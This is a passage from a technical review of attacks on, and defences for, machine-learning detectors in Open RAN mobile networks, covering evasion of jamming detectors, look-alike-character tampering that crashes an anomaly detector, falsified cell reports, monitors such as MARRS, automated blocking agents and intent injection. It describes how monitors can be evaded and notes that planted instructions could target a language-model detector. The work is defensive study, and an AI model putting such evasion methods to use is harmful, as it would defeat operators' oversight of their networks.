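Evidence from malware detection suggests that updating the model would weaken the attack without ending it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), altered files that fooled a model known to the attackers 90% of the time fooled a retrained version 35% of the time. Attackers who prepared their files against several models at once did better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained an image model on pictures containing universal changes, then calculated a new change for it. The new change altered 76% of verdicts, down from 94% before retraining, and a second round of retraining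 brought no further improvement.

After an update, the attacker can also train a new surrogate. The attacker can collect 3,000 spectrograms in 25 minutes, at one every half second. If the operator updates the detector every week, the attacker would have most of the week to use the new surrogate.

But half of those 3,000 spectrograms showed jamming, which may be rare in a real network. The attacker would have to wait for someone else's jammer or use their own. The detector would still be working at that point and would raise an alarm each time, so the preparation may be easier to notice than the attack itself.

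Ordinary drift could also interfere with the attack. The researchers recorded all their spectrograms on one frequency with one kind of traffic, so they could not test whether a change prepared at night would still work in a busy cell at noon.

The effect of an update depends mainly on its training data. If the operator retrains the detector on inputs from the shared database, some of them may contain the attacker's change. If these inputs are labeled correctly, they would serve as adversarial training against that change. But if the operator uses the detector's own predictions as labels, the new model would learn to classify jammed signals containing the change as clean, which would turn the evasion attack into a poisoning attack.

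## Tampered telemetry that crashed an anomaly detector

The malicious xApp in the jamming experiment had to calculate a change that would mislead the detector. An xApp with write access to the shared data layer can sometimes disable a detector much more simply, by storing data that the detector cannot read. In August 2025, Dayaratne and colleagues replaced letters in five signalling messages with look-alike characters from other alphabets, and the anomaly detector that read the messages crashed.

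### Five altered messages

The detector looks for blind denial of service, an attack that silently disconnects a subscriber. The core network gives each phone a temporary identity (TMSI), and the base station gives it a temporary number for the radio connection (RNTI). An attacker who has learned a victim's TMSI uses it in a connection request. Nothing in this early message proves who sent it, so the network accepts it and drops the victim's connection. In the telemetry, the attack appears as a connection request that combines a TMSI already in use with a new RNTI.

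The dataset contained 1,016 messages from four smartphone models and a network emulator. The original recordings included only three attacks, so the researchers added 17, bringing the share of attacks to about 2%. They then altered two attack messages and three harmless ones.

Wen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *6G-XSec*, had developed the detector, an autoencoder that judges a window of consecutive messages. Dayaratne and colleagues trained ten versions, one for each window size from 1 to 10, on 700 harmless messages and tested them on the rest. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks found):

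F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On unaltered messages, F1 was above 0.75 at most window sizes. All ten versions of the detector crashed at the first altered message and processed nothing after it.

### Why the detector crashed

A neural network needs numbers as input, so Wen and colleagues used one-hot encoding, which turns each known message name into a list of zeros with a single 1 in that name's position. With only three names, a connection request might become (1, 0, 0) and the network's reply (0, 1, 0). A Latin C and a Cyrillic С look the same to a person, but a computer stores them as different characters. The encoder had no position for the altered name, so the program stopped with an error before the autoencoder received the message.

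The crash is an ordinary software fault. Wen and colleagues assumed that everything inside the Open RAN controllers was trustworthy, so their design did not have to handle an xApp that tampers with stored messages. Mobile standards define the message names, so a detector can easily check each name against a list before encoding it.

Dayaratne and colleagues note that error handling could prevent the crash when a name isn't on the list, but the detector might then skip the messages it cannot read. In their experiment, it would have skipped two of the 20 attacks. An attacker who altered every attack message could hide all of them, and the detector would still seem to the operator to be working normally.

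Raising an alarm for every unknown name would be safer, since a base station has no reason to send Cyrillic letters. The software could also convert look-alikes back to Latin letters and pass the message to the detector. An upgrade that introduced a new message type would cause false alarms until the operator added the name to the list.

A name check does not stop an attacker who writes a valid but false value. The same xApp could replace one permitted message name with another, or change the TMSI, and the autoencoder would process the result without an error. Restricting write access would prevent both kinds of tampering, and having the base station digitally sign each message would at least reveal them.

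### A language model as the detector

Dayaratne and colleagues instead proposed replacing the autoencoder with a language model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, without training it for the task. A language model breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so it does not need a fixed list of message names. Llama processed all 1,016 messages without crashing and took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per new message, depending on the window size.

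The language model detected attacks poorly, with F1 between 0.087 and 0.319. A detector that found 10 of 20 attacks and raised 33 false alarms would score about 0.32. Comparing these scores with the autoencoder's 0.75 is slightly unfair to the language model, which was tested on all 1,016 messages, while the autoencoder was tested only on the 316 not used for training. If all 20 attacks were among those 316, a detector that caught every attack and flagged 1% of harmless messages would score about 0.93 on the smaller set but 0.80 on the full one. Even so, the experiment gives an operator little reason to prefer the language model, since an autoencoder with a name check would also have kept running and would probably have detected more attacks.

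The researchers expected better prompts to help, and a second experiment in October 2025 supported this. *From Description to Detection* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and the same 1,016 messages, but mixed messages from different phones, as in a live network. The prompt described the attack in one sentence. Ordinary code also found the previous message with the same TMSI and added it to the prompt. With a window of one message, the model found all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms and classified all five altered messages correctly.

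Larger windows made it much worse. In the table, a window counts as an attack if it contains any attack message. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, gives the score of a detector that raises an alarm for every window.

| Messages per window | Language model, F1 | Autoencoder, F1 | Alarm for every window, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
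| 5 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

With ten messages, the language model did worse than a detector that flags everything. Its perfect score for single messages depended on the earlier message from the lookup, without which it missed all 20 attacks. Given that message, the model mainly had to detect that the TMSI was the same and the RNTI was different, which a few lines of code could also do. A phone that reconnects after losing its signal may produce the same pattern, so an operator would need to know how often the model or the code flags such phones.

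The lookup also gives an attacker another target. If a malicious xApp changed the stored TMSI instead of the message name, the code might not find the earlier message. The xApp could also insert instructions for the language model into the stored text. Neither experiment tested either attack.

Zero false alarms on 996 harmless messages is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. A detector with a true rate of 0.3%, which is far too high for a busy network, would produce the same result about one time in 20.

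The main attraction of a language model is that an operator can describe a new attack in words instead of collecting examples. To test this, Dayaratne and colleagues had six language models write 150 descriptions of the same attack. Descriptions that left out essential facts hardly worked. Even among the 37 most complete ones, the median F1 was only 0.33, and just one gave a perfect result. An operator would still need labelled examples of the attack to find out which description works.

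Four other small models found all 20 attacks with the original prompt but flagged between 3% and 67% of harmless messages. The worst of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before answering, took 6.7 seconds per message, far too long for the fast controller. On a different attack, which tricks a phone into revealing its permanent identity, the larger GPT-4o scored 1.0 and Llama scored 0. Both models missed an attack that blocks the network's messages to a phone, because no single message reveals it.

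All of these models are old, and current ones may do much better. But small models are better suited to the fast controller's one-second limit, and even a detector that takes 0.03 seconds per message can process only about 33 a second if it handles them one at a time.

Language models may be more useful for investigating alarms that another detector has raised. Wen, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MobiLLM*, designed such a system for the slow controller, where a few extra seconds matter less. They gave it ten recorded samples of signalling attacks, five times each, and asked it to match each to an entry in a public catalogue of mobile network attacks. The correct entry came first 72% of the time and was among the first three 94% of the time. Every sample was an attack, so the test did not measure how well the system recognises false alarms.

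### A cell that lies about its own performance

A false measurement may look valid on its own but contradict other measurements. Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues built a monitor that looks for such contradictions (*Rogue Cell*, 2025). They designed it for networks where several companies operate cells and earn money for each phone they serve, which gives each company a reason to make its cells look better than they are.

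In Open RAN, a group of xApps can decide which cell serves which phone. One predicts the quality of service a phone would get from each nearby cell, and another moves the phone accordingly. In the APATE attack, a malicious cell trains a surrogate of the prediction model, uses it to find false KPIs that lead to a high predicted quality, and reports them to the controller. The cell needs no access to the shared data layer, because the controller stores its reports as genuine data.

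The researchers tested APATE on a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones, connected to the O-RAN Software Community's version of the fast controller. The malicious cell served 10.6 phones on average, compared with 4.3 without the attack. The paper reports this as a 248.5% increase, but the cell served 248.5% of its normal number, which is a 148.5% increase. A neighbouring cell's average fell from 14.3 phones to 8.2. Signatures would not stop this attack, because the malicious cell can correctly sign its own false reports.

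### How MARRS checks a cell against its neighbours

MARRS, the monitor, learns how the measurements in a network normally relate to each other. For example, when phones leave one cell, nearby cells should gain some of them. It uses 11 measurements per cell, including throughput, signal strength and the number of phones arriving and leaving.

Each cell has two autoencoders. The first compresses a short series x<sub>i</sub> of measurements from cell i into a smaller set of numbers e<sub>i</sub>. MARRS then combines these with the average for the other cells:

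z<sub>i</sub> = (e<sub>i</sub>, average of e<sub>j</sub> over all other cells j)

The second autoencoder reconstructs the original measurements x<sub>i</sub> from z<sub>i</sub>. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, MARRS marks the cell's report as untrusted. The researchers trained this autoencoder only on simulations without attacks.

In the test, MARRS found all the malicious reports, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy was 99.2% and its F1 was 0.978. These figures imply that it flagged about 1% of harmless reports. At that rate, an operator checking 1,000 cells once a minute would get about 14,400 false alarms a day. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which an operator could not do without labelled attacks.

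They compared MARRS with simpler methods, including an ordinary autoencoder with an F1 of 0.884, and report that all the methods were tested on the same data. However, the published scores imply that about 18% of the reports were malicious in the MARRS test and nearly half in the ordinary autoencoder's test. This makes it hard to tell how much the information from neighbouring cells improved detection.

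The APATE attacker had a surrogate of the prediction model but not of the monitor, MARRS. An attacker with surrogates of both could search for reports that attract phones without exceeding the monitor's threshold. The relationships between measurements would limit which reports the attacker could use, as they did at the water treatment plant, but the researchers did not test how much the attacker could still gain.

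### Checks on messages, measurements and xApps

*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* combines three checks. The first searches messages from base stations for the patterns of 100 known attacks. It found all 100, as expected when the patterns are already known, and checked a routine report in less than a millisecond. An attacker can avoid this check by changing the pattern.

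The second check is an LSTM that looks for false KPIs in a sequence of ten records from one phone. In simulated attacks that inflated a phone's measurements by factors of 1.2 to 1.5, the LSTM detected 98.0% to 99.4% of the false records and flagged only 0.01% to 0.02% of harmless ones. Its false-positive rate is far lower than that of MARRS, but 500 phones that each report once a second would still cause at least 4,320 false alarms a day. Smaller changes may also be harder to find. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) reports that detection rates in an earlier study by the same group ranged from 62% to 99%, depending on how much the attacker inflated the values.

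The third check looks for changes to an xApp while it is running. The controller sends the xApp a random number and asks for a cryptographic fingerprint of its program code, calculated with that number. A wrong answer means someone has changed the code. The check detected all the code the researchers injected. However, an xApp that was malicious when the operator installed it would pass, because the fingerprint would match the installed version.

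With 500 phones, the message and KPI checks delayed the data by less than 80 milliseconds, which is short enough for a one-second control loop but too long for the fastest ones. A bigger problem than the delay is that the checks examine data on arrival, before the xApps read it from a shared database. A malicious xApp with write access could alter the data after the check, as in the look-alike experiment. To prevent this, the operator would have to restrict write access or check the data again just before use.

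In a 2025 study listed by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Kakani and colleagues placed their defence closer to the model under attack, in an xApp that combines three methods. The xApp looks for unusual sequences of measurements, compares the output of several neural networks, and uses gradients to look for signs of manipulation. The researchers tested it against the Carlini–Wagner attack and an attack that makes many small changes in the direction of the gradient. The gradient attack lowered the detector's accuracy to about 10%, and the defence raised it to as much as 93%. The defence was less successful against the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the detector still made twice as many errors as before the attack.

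### Ordinary change or tampering

A monitor that has learned what normal measurements look like may mistake drift for tampering. None of these studies tested this properly. The simulated network used for MARRS had the same six cells throughout, with no upgrades, new sites or unusual events. MARRS also needs a separate pair of autoencoders for each cell, so a new cell would have no monitor until it had produced enough data. The new cell's measurements would alter the average that MARRS uses to assess all the other cells.

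The test of the three-part defence left out radio effects such as fading and interference. The researchers warn that their LSTM may raise false alarms if the training data do not cover all legitimate conditions, and that it may miss slow, stealthy poisoning. The very low false-positive rate therefore applies to an emulated network much more regular than a real one.

Aizikovich and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by judging several reports together. In one version, MARRS marks a cell as untrusted only if most of the reports in a sequence exceed the threshold. This removed all false alarms in their test, but MARRS missed some malicious reports. If errors were independent and affected 1% of harmless reports, a majority of three reports would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But after a software upgrade, every report from a cell may look unusual for the same reason, and a majority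 vote would not prevent the false alarm.

An operator could measure this problem by running a monitor on stored telemetry from past upgrades, new sites and large public events, and counting the alarms. Regular retraining would reduce false alarms, but it could expose the monitor to slow poisoning like that of the Abilene detector.

### What no monitor can detect

Better training cannot solve every case. Suppose two measurements of a cell's load disagree, one giving 40% and the other 80%. If either could be false, no monitor can determine which is correct. A third independent measurement makes it possible to identify the correct one, as long as at most one of the three is false.

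Al-Eryani generalises this to networks in which the load on one cell affects the others. A monitor takes over from a learned controller when the network is about to become overloaded. If an attacker can falsify any q measurement channels, the monitor can prevent overload without interrupting a healthy network only if the network's state can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. Otherwise, an attacker can make a safe and an unsafe network produce identical measurements, and no detector can tell them apart, however much data it has learned from. The full guarantee assumes noiseless measurements, but the impossibility result does not.

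The proof distinguishes measurements from phones, which an attacker may control, from counters inside the base station, which a phone cannot forge. In Al-Eryani's model of six cells, adding a third trusted counter raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six, which was every channel that came from phones. With only two counters, the monitor tolerated two false channels if the counters were in adjacent cells, but only one if they were as far apart as possible. These numbers apply to one simplified network, but an operator could use the same calculation to decide which measurements to protect first.

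If a malicious xApp can rewrite everything in the shared data layer, the monitor has no trusted measurements there. It would need data that arrive by another route or are signed by the base station.

An attacker can also influence a controller without falsifying any telemetry. A group of phones can create real congestion in a cell and report it truthfully. The reports would have valid signatures and consistent measurements, so they would correctly pass a telemetry check. The operator would need other evidence to discover that someone had caused the congestion on purpose.

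## Automatic response: when a detector may act on its own

If a detector blocks traffic without waiting for an analyst to review the alarm, a false alarm can disconnect subscribers rather than just take up some of the analyst's time. An attacker who can trigger a false alarm can then use the detector to disconnect the operator's customers.

### How a blocking agent decides

In *TwinGuard* (2025), Gupta, O'Driscoll and colleagues at the University of Surrey present a system that automatically blocks attacks on Open RAN. It combines a reinforcement-learning agent with a digital twin, a software copy of the network that updates every few milliseconds. The agent also learns from the twin which activity is normal, according to Piacente's *Un sistema de defensa impulsado por IA detiene los ciberataques* (2026).

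The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) describes the general form of such an agent. It observes the network's state, chooses a countermeasure, and has to balance security against uninterrupted service and the use of resources. At each step t, the agent sees a state s<sub>t</sub>, takes an action a<sub>t</sub> and receives a reward r<sub>t</sub>. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total

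E [ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub> ]

where γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. For an agent that guards handovers, the state could include the number of requests per second in each cell, and the actions could be to allow, delay or block them. The reward could fall with every attack that gets through and every genuine user the agent blocks.

The balance between those two penalties determines how readily the agent blocks. Suppose a missed attack costs C<sub>M</sub>, a wrong block costs C<sub>B</sub>, and the probability of an attack is p. Blocking then costs (1 − p) · C<sub>B</sub> on average and waiting costs p · C<sub>M</sub>, so the agent should block when

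p > C<sub>B</sub> / (C<sub>B</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>)

If a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a wrong block, the agent should block whenever the probability of an attack is above 10%. When the probability is just above 10%, about nine in ten blocks would hit genuine users.

The agent also has to estimate p correctly. If half of its training cases were attacks, a pattern that meant a 99% chance of an attack in training would mean only about a 0.1% chance in the network from the earlier base-rate example. An agent that still used the 99% estimate there would block far too often.

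### Two floods in two test networks

The University of Surrey's *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second* describes tests in a simulated Open RAN network with several cells and in a virtual 5G core network. The core network tests used the open-source software OpenAirInterface with FlexRIC, a software version of the fast controller.

The researchers tested two attacks. In a handover flood, fake signals overwhelm the system that moves phones between cells. In a subscription flood, a malicious xApp sends the controller so many requests for data that normal operation suffers. TwinGuard detected and blocked attacks in under 100 milliseconds in both environments. In the same announcement, Gupta says it took under 10 milliseconds. The announcement does not explain the difference, but one figure may cover only the agent's decision and the other the whole response.

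The university justifies TwinGuard partly by citing attackers who imitate normal traffic or escalate slowly, but the two attacks it names are floods, which are comparatively easy to notice. A fixed limit on how many subscriptions each xApp may request might stop the second flood without any machine learning. The university doesn't compare TwinGuard with such a limit in its announcement or give a false-positive rate.

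It also mentions no test against an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Piacente lists resistance to attempts to fool the model among the remaining challenges, along with representative training data and compatibility between suppliers. The results therefore show that the system can respond quickly to two known attacks, but not that it can safely act on a network without supervision.

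### What a wrong block costs

If a cell receives 600 genuine handover requests an hour, or 14,400 a day, a defence that checks each request and blocks only the ones it flags would wrongly block about 14 a day at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one in five of the affected phones loses its connection before it finds another cell, the defence would cut off about three users a day.

The same error rate does far more damage if each alarm triggers a broader block. A flood may seem to come from many senders, so the defence might instead check the whole cell once a second and stop all incoming handovers for 30 seconds after an alarm. On average it would run for 1,000 seconds before a false alarm and then block the cell for 30. The share of time lost is

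B / (B + w/α) = 30 / (30 + 1/0.001) ≈ 2.9%

where B is the length of a block, w is the time between checks and α is the false-positive rate per check.

| What the defence blocks | Genuine handovers blocked per cell and day | Users cut off per cell and day | Users cut off per day in 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request it flags | 14 | 3 | 2,900 |
| All incoming handovers for 30 seconds | 420 | 84 | 84,000 |

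This calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over the day, but they are more likely at busy moments. A train carrying 300 phones that enters the cell within ten seconds produces 30 requests a second, 180 times the cell's average. If the defence misclassifies this as a flood, it blocks the passengers' phones just as they move out of range of the previous cell, and far more than one in five may lose their connection.

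### How an attacker could provoke a block

An attacker can produce such false alarms on purpose. If one second of fake requests triggers a 30-second block, the attacker can keep disrupting service by sending another second of requests each time the block ends. The requests only have to resemble the beginning of a flood, so a defence that tries to anticipate attacks by acting on weaker evidence is easier to trigger.

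The attacker may even be able to choose the victim. Some early signalling messages carry no proof of who sent them, which made the blind denial-of-service attack in the previous section possible. Someone who sent suspicious messages under a subscriber's temporary identity could get the defence to block that subscriber. Inside the controller, an xApp that can tamper with telemetry could make another xApp, such as a competitor's product or a security application, seem to be flooding the system.

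Attackers can also target the digital twin. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) warns of "twin drift", in which an attacker poisons, replays or delays the data that update the twin, so that it no longer matches the network. For example, if an attacker replays the previous night's quiet traffic to the twin, the morning rush may look like an attack. *What is ORAN Digital Twin?*, a page from a Surrey-led project, also lists malicious attacks during data collection as a threat to the twin's accuracy.

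### The case for speed

The main argument for accepting these risks is that people react too slowly. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that carry messages for vehicles, industrial robots and remote surgery. Some of these services must complete an exchange within 1 to 10 milliseconds, but sending traffic to a detector in a distant data centre takes 80 to 120 milliseconds, so a vehicle may have failed to brake by the time an alarm arrives. According to the paper, no human-supervised centre could assess the expected volume of telemetry in real time either.

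They propose a time limit for each slice that covers all three stages of a response, measured at the slow end and not on average. For the most critical slices, the condition is

p<sub>99</sub>(sensing) + p<sub>99</sub>(detection) + p<sub>99</sub>(mitigation) ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>

where p<sub>99</sub> is the time within which a stage finishes in 99% of cases, and τ<sub>max</sub> is the longest delay the service can safely tolerate. A response that takes just under 100 milliseconds would fail this test for a slice with a 10-millisecond limit. It could still be useful against a flood that needs several seconds to overwhelm its target.

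For ordinary mobile service, an operator can directly compare the harm from wrong blocks with the harm from waiting for an analyst. Suppose a flood stops all handovers into the example cell, and an analyst needs five minutes to approve a countermeasure. About 50 genuine handovers fail in that time. An automatic defence that blocks single requests causes 14 wrong blocks a day, so it is worthwhile if it prevents one such attack every three and a half days. The broader version causes 420 wrong blocks a day, so it would have to prevent more than eight attacks a day. The number it needs to prevent is actually higher, because it also stops genuine handovers during a real flood.

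If approval takes an hour instead, 600 handovers fail, and preventing one attack every 34 hours would justify even the broader block. The decision therefore depends on the detector, how often attacks occur and how quickly the operator's staff respond.

Automatic blocking is easier to justify against a subscription flood because the defence has to stop only one xApp, and Open RAN base stations must keep serving phones even if the whole fast controller fails. Blocking an xApp by mistake would usually just make the network somewhat less efficient, but it could do more harm if that xApp performs a security task or other xApps depend on it.

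A system that responds quickly in a test may also slow down when many decisions are waiting. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 groups of papers on systems that interpret requests and choose network actions. Fifty claimed that their system was fast enough for a control loop or time limit, but only four supported this with matching measurements. In one of the review's own tests, a system met a 10-second limit for every request when requests arrived alone, but for none when about five arrived per second.

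A queue would delay a security agent in the same way as these systems, which were not intrusion detectors. An agent that needs 50 milliseconds per decision and works on one case at a time can handle 20 cases a second. If a flood produces 25 cases a second, 100 are waiting after 20 seconds, and a new one has to wait five seconds.

### Malicious requests to an automated network

Requests, as well as alarms, can trigger automatic actions. In an intent-based network, an operator or business customer states the result they want (the intent), and software translates it into network settings. Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* reports on a 2026 study by the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs in which an attacker with a stolen access key hides malicious requests among legitimate ones. Such requests could redirect traffic, shut down a service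 or create a backdoor, though the experiments covered only their detection.

The researchers constructed 1,100 requests, partly with a language model. They wrote 20 malicious requests and nine variants of each. One variant replaced a rule that discards and logs certain traffic with a differently worded rule that also discards the traffic but logs less. A simple filter for 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious requests, so most contained no obviously suspicious wording.

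The two new detectors therefore looked at up to six consecutive requests, because the timing of an attacker's requests might reveal the attack. The researchers tested four arrival patterns, in which malicious requests came at a steady average pace, at random, increasingly fast or increasingly slowly.

| Method | What it examines | Malicious cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| List of 88 terms | single requests | about 10% |
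| Earlier detector | single requests | roughly half to 60% |
| Detector trained on labelled examples | up to six requests in a row | about 75% to 96%, depending on the pattern |
| Detector trained on normal activity | up to six requests in a row | about two thirds at a steady pace, more than any other method in the other three patterns |

Looking at several requests together clearly helped, but the detection rates are hard to apply to a real network. To imitate ambiguous cases, the researchers labelled 40 malicious requests as harmless and 90 harmless ones as malicious. If the 20 originals and their 180 variants were the only malicious requests, 250 requests ended up labelled malicious, and more than a third of those were harmless. The detection rate therefore partly measures how well a detector reproduces the wrong labels.

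Malicious requests were also very common in the data. If 250 of the 1,100 requests had a malicious label and the researchers mixed them evenly, about 79% of all runs of six would contain at least one. A detector that flagged every run would catch every attack and be right about four times in five. Help Net Security does not give the share of harmless runs that each detector flagged, so an operator cannot tell how much work the alarms would cause.

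The attacker could also send requests in a timing pattern outside the four tested. Even at the best detection rate, one malicious run in 25 goes undetected, and the network would carry out the requests in it.

Flagged runs were meant to go to a person for review. Rejecting them automatically would be much riskier, because one malicious request in a run of six could cause the five legitimate ones to be rejected too. An attacker could block a customer's urgent request by placing a conspicuous one next to it.

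Checking the format of a request offers little protection, since a malicious request can be well formed. Li and colleagues note that the mobile standards for intents include a feasibility check before the network fulfils a request. This check can reject a request that needs more capacity than exists, but a harmful redirection may be feasible. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow if one large AI model interprets requests for the whole network, because hidden instructions could then affect many functions at once. That paper presents a vision of future networks and reports no measurements.

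### Limiting what an automatic response can do

A limit on the scope and duration of a block works even when the detector is wrong. Suppose the operator allows the defence to block a cell for at most 30 seconds an hour without approval. If the example cell's 600 hourly handovers were spread evenly, wrong blocks would stop at most about five of them, or 0.8%. An attacker who provoked the block just as the train arrived could still stop about 300, because the time limit doesn't restrict how many users a block affects. A real flood that outlasted the permitted block would also continue until someone approved further action.

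In its project *combining cyber awareness and digital twins for autonomous operations*, the telecom industry association TM Forum wants operators to rank actions by "blast radius", meaning how much of the network an incident could affect. Operators could use the same measure to decide which countermeasures need approval. Closing a cell to new phones, for example, has a much larger blast radius than slowing down one xApp.

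A second safeguard is the ability to reverse an automatic action. *Service-oriented Attention HAPPO for xApps Coordination in Digital Twin Enabled AI-RAN* (He, Shojafar and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a system that coordinates four xApps and includes a "safe rollback", tested on an emulator. The system was designed to make the xApps work well together, so the test is only indirect evidence about security. According to *xApp Distillation*, the O-RAN Alliance's rules for conflicting xApps either ignore some xApps or undo their actions, which can lead to the same action in different network conditions. Restoring the settings from ten minutes ago may be wrong if traffic has changed. A rollback also cannot restore a dropped call, so a block that expires automatically is safer than one that lasts until somebody notices the mistake.

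An operator can also test an action before carrying it out. *OpenTwin* (2026) tries each xApp's action in a digital twin and allows it only if the predicted result is safe, while limiting the error rate. This could prevent a block that would obviously overload neighbouring cells. But if the same twin supplies the evidence for the alarm and also tests the response, an attacker who misleads the twin may defeat both, so the test should use at least some measurements from another source.

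The operator then has to check that the action had the intended effect. Li and colleagues distinguish equipment's acknowledgement that it received a command from a verified outcome. *OpenTwin* describes a control request that was counted as successful although the network never applied it. A defence that relied on the acknowledgement could report that an attack had stopped while it was still going on, or that a block had been lifted while it still kept users out.

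People cannot approve every action a detector takes. In the network of 1,000 cells, the narrow defence would make 14,400 wrong blocks a day. Reviewing those alone, at one minute each, would fill 30 eight-hour shifts, and overworked analysts might approve everything. But cybersecurity experts, whom Piacente cites without naming, warn against leaving decisions entirely to automated systems. It makes more sense to let the system take small, short actions under rules written in advance and have people review blocks that are broad or need extending. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* uses the first part of this approach by linking its detectors to countermeasures that follow set policies.

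The right limits also depend on who uses the network. *Project AURA targets security gaps in private 5G* (Daws, 2026) describes a £2.4 million project to develop an automated security layer for private 5G networks in critical national infrastructure. On such a network, a mistaken block could disconnect a pump or a safety sensor instead of a phone. The operator would need a list of devices that the system may not disconnect without approval, even if this gives an attacker who takes over one of them more time to act.

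## Security rules and the record of real breaches

An operator sets its own limits on what a detector may block. It can also adopt the O-RAN Alliance's security requirements for the applications that share a controller with the detector, which specify how to authenticate an xApp or rApp and control its access to data. These requirements address the kind of attack researchers demonstrate in laboratories. In recent telecom breaches where the route is known, intruders got in by other means, such as stolen passwords and a previously unknown software flaw.

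### How an xApp gets access

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.01 of the Alliance's text. An xApp has to go through these steps before it can use the fast controller's data:

1. The supplier signs the software package, and so does the operator or its cloud provider. The cloud platform checks both signatures, and checks that nobody has altered the package, before it starts the xApp.
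2. The xApp creates a pair of cryptographic keys and asks the controller to register it. The controller checks that the xApp holds the private key and assigns it a unique identifier.
3. The operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing that identifier.
4. The xApp presents the certificate when it connects to the controller's services, and the controller proves its own identity in return.
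5. The controller authenticates the xApp again when it registers with the shared data layer, and has to authorise it before it can fetch or store anything.

This makes it hard to run an unregistered xApp or impersonate a registered one. The operator's policies determine which data a registered xApp may change. Under a guideline in the text, an xApp "should" have only the permissions it needs. In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement ("shall"), so version 9.01 only recommended this limit for the controller's services, though it required one for the underlying cloud resources.

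Operators can enforce such limits through roles. For example, a jamming detector's role could let it read radio measurements and store its own results, but not overwrite the measurements. Gajjar and colleagues add that finer rules can depend on an xApp's function or the situation.

The controller must also check that values from base stations are valid, which in practice means within a set range, and that they do not arrive too fast. If the permitted range for signal strength is −120 to −40 dBm, the check rejects a report of −20 dBm but accepts a false report of −70 dBm when the true value is −95 dBm. Like the checks on arriving data described earlier, this check misses any change an xApp makes to stored values.

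### What newer versions say about machine learning

The table of contents of version 9.01 lists no clause on machine learning, although researchers had raised the subject years before. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022) set out the access and knowledge an attacker would need for each type of attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*. The group, from Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom, also demonstrated an attack on a model that steers phones between cells.

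The Alliance has since added the subject in version 14.00, dated February 2026. According to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025*, that version introduced continuous security monitoring of machine learning and checks on the software that a model depends on. The Alliance also added entries on evasion attacks to its separate threat analysis, updated the same month.

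A summary by the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists 14 mandatory items under AI security, including adversarial training, model distillation, ensembles, "model agility via retraining" and the prevention of data poisoning. Some of these had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. Retraining exposed the Abilene detector to poisoning, and ordinary ensembles and defensive distillation gave little protection. The summary sets no maximum false-negative or false-positive rate under attack, so a supplier could apply every technique on the list and still deliver a detector that is easy to fool.

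A more general requirement, that software must keep working when it receives unexpected inputs, may do more good. The anomaly detector that crashed on a Cyrillic letter would fail this requirement, and a tester could find the fault in minutes.

Version 15.00 followed in July 2026. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) describes new requirements for preventing unauthorised software installation and for managing failed updates and rollbacks. These rules would also apply to a retrained model that an operator delivers as part of an xApp update. They would cover a failed installation, but not a model that installs correctly and detects fewer attacks.

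### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who supplied an xApp and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If an attacker has compromised the supplier, the supplier's signature on the malicious version is still valid. The Alliance requires a signed list of software components with every delivery. This list helps an operator find libraries with known vulnerabilities, but not malicious code hidden in a component. In February 2026 the Alliance named supply-chain protection among the areas that needed further specification.

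A signature also doesn't show how an xApp will behave once it is running, and Gajjar and colleagues report that most controllers do not monitor this behaviour. They cite earlier work in which signed xApps extracted data or manipulated the scheduling of radio transmissions, and a warning in a US government review that dormant code often escapes checks at installation. Version 14.00 partly closes this gap with alarms for packet floods and unusual resource use. An xApp that floods the controller with requests would probably trigger these alarms, but one that alters a few stored KPIs might not use noticeably more processor time or memory than a harmless xApp.

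Over-broad write access is a configuration problem. An operator may give a role write permission when it only needs to read, and nothing visibly goes wrong until someone abuses it. In the slides *Security of xApps*, Grottendieck presents a concept for automatically checking xApps' privileges, which could catch such mistakes before installation. Grottendieck also credits the Alliance with good progress but describes its specifications as not yet fully consistent on security.

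The Alliance's long-term goal is a zero-trust architecture, in which no component gets access just because it is inside the network. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) compared the specifications with US zero-trust guidance and identified remaining gaps. By the Alliance's assessment, the specifications reached the "Initial" level in March 2026, the second of four levels in a model from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The assessment excludes contextual information beyond identity, so an operator who wants to restrict an xApp that has begun to behave strangely has to design that rule without the Alliance's help.

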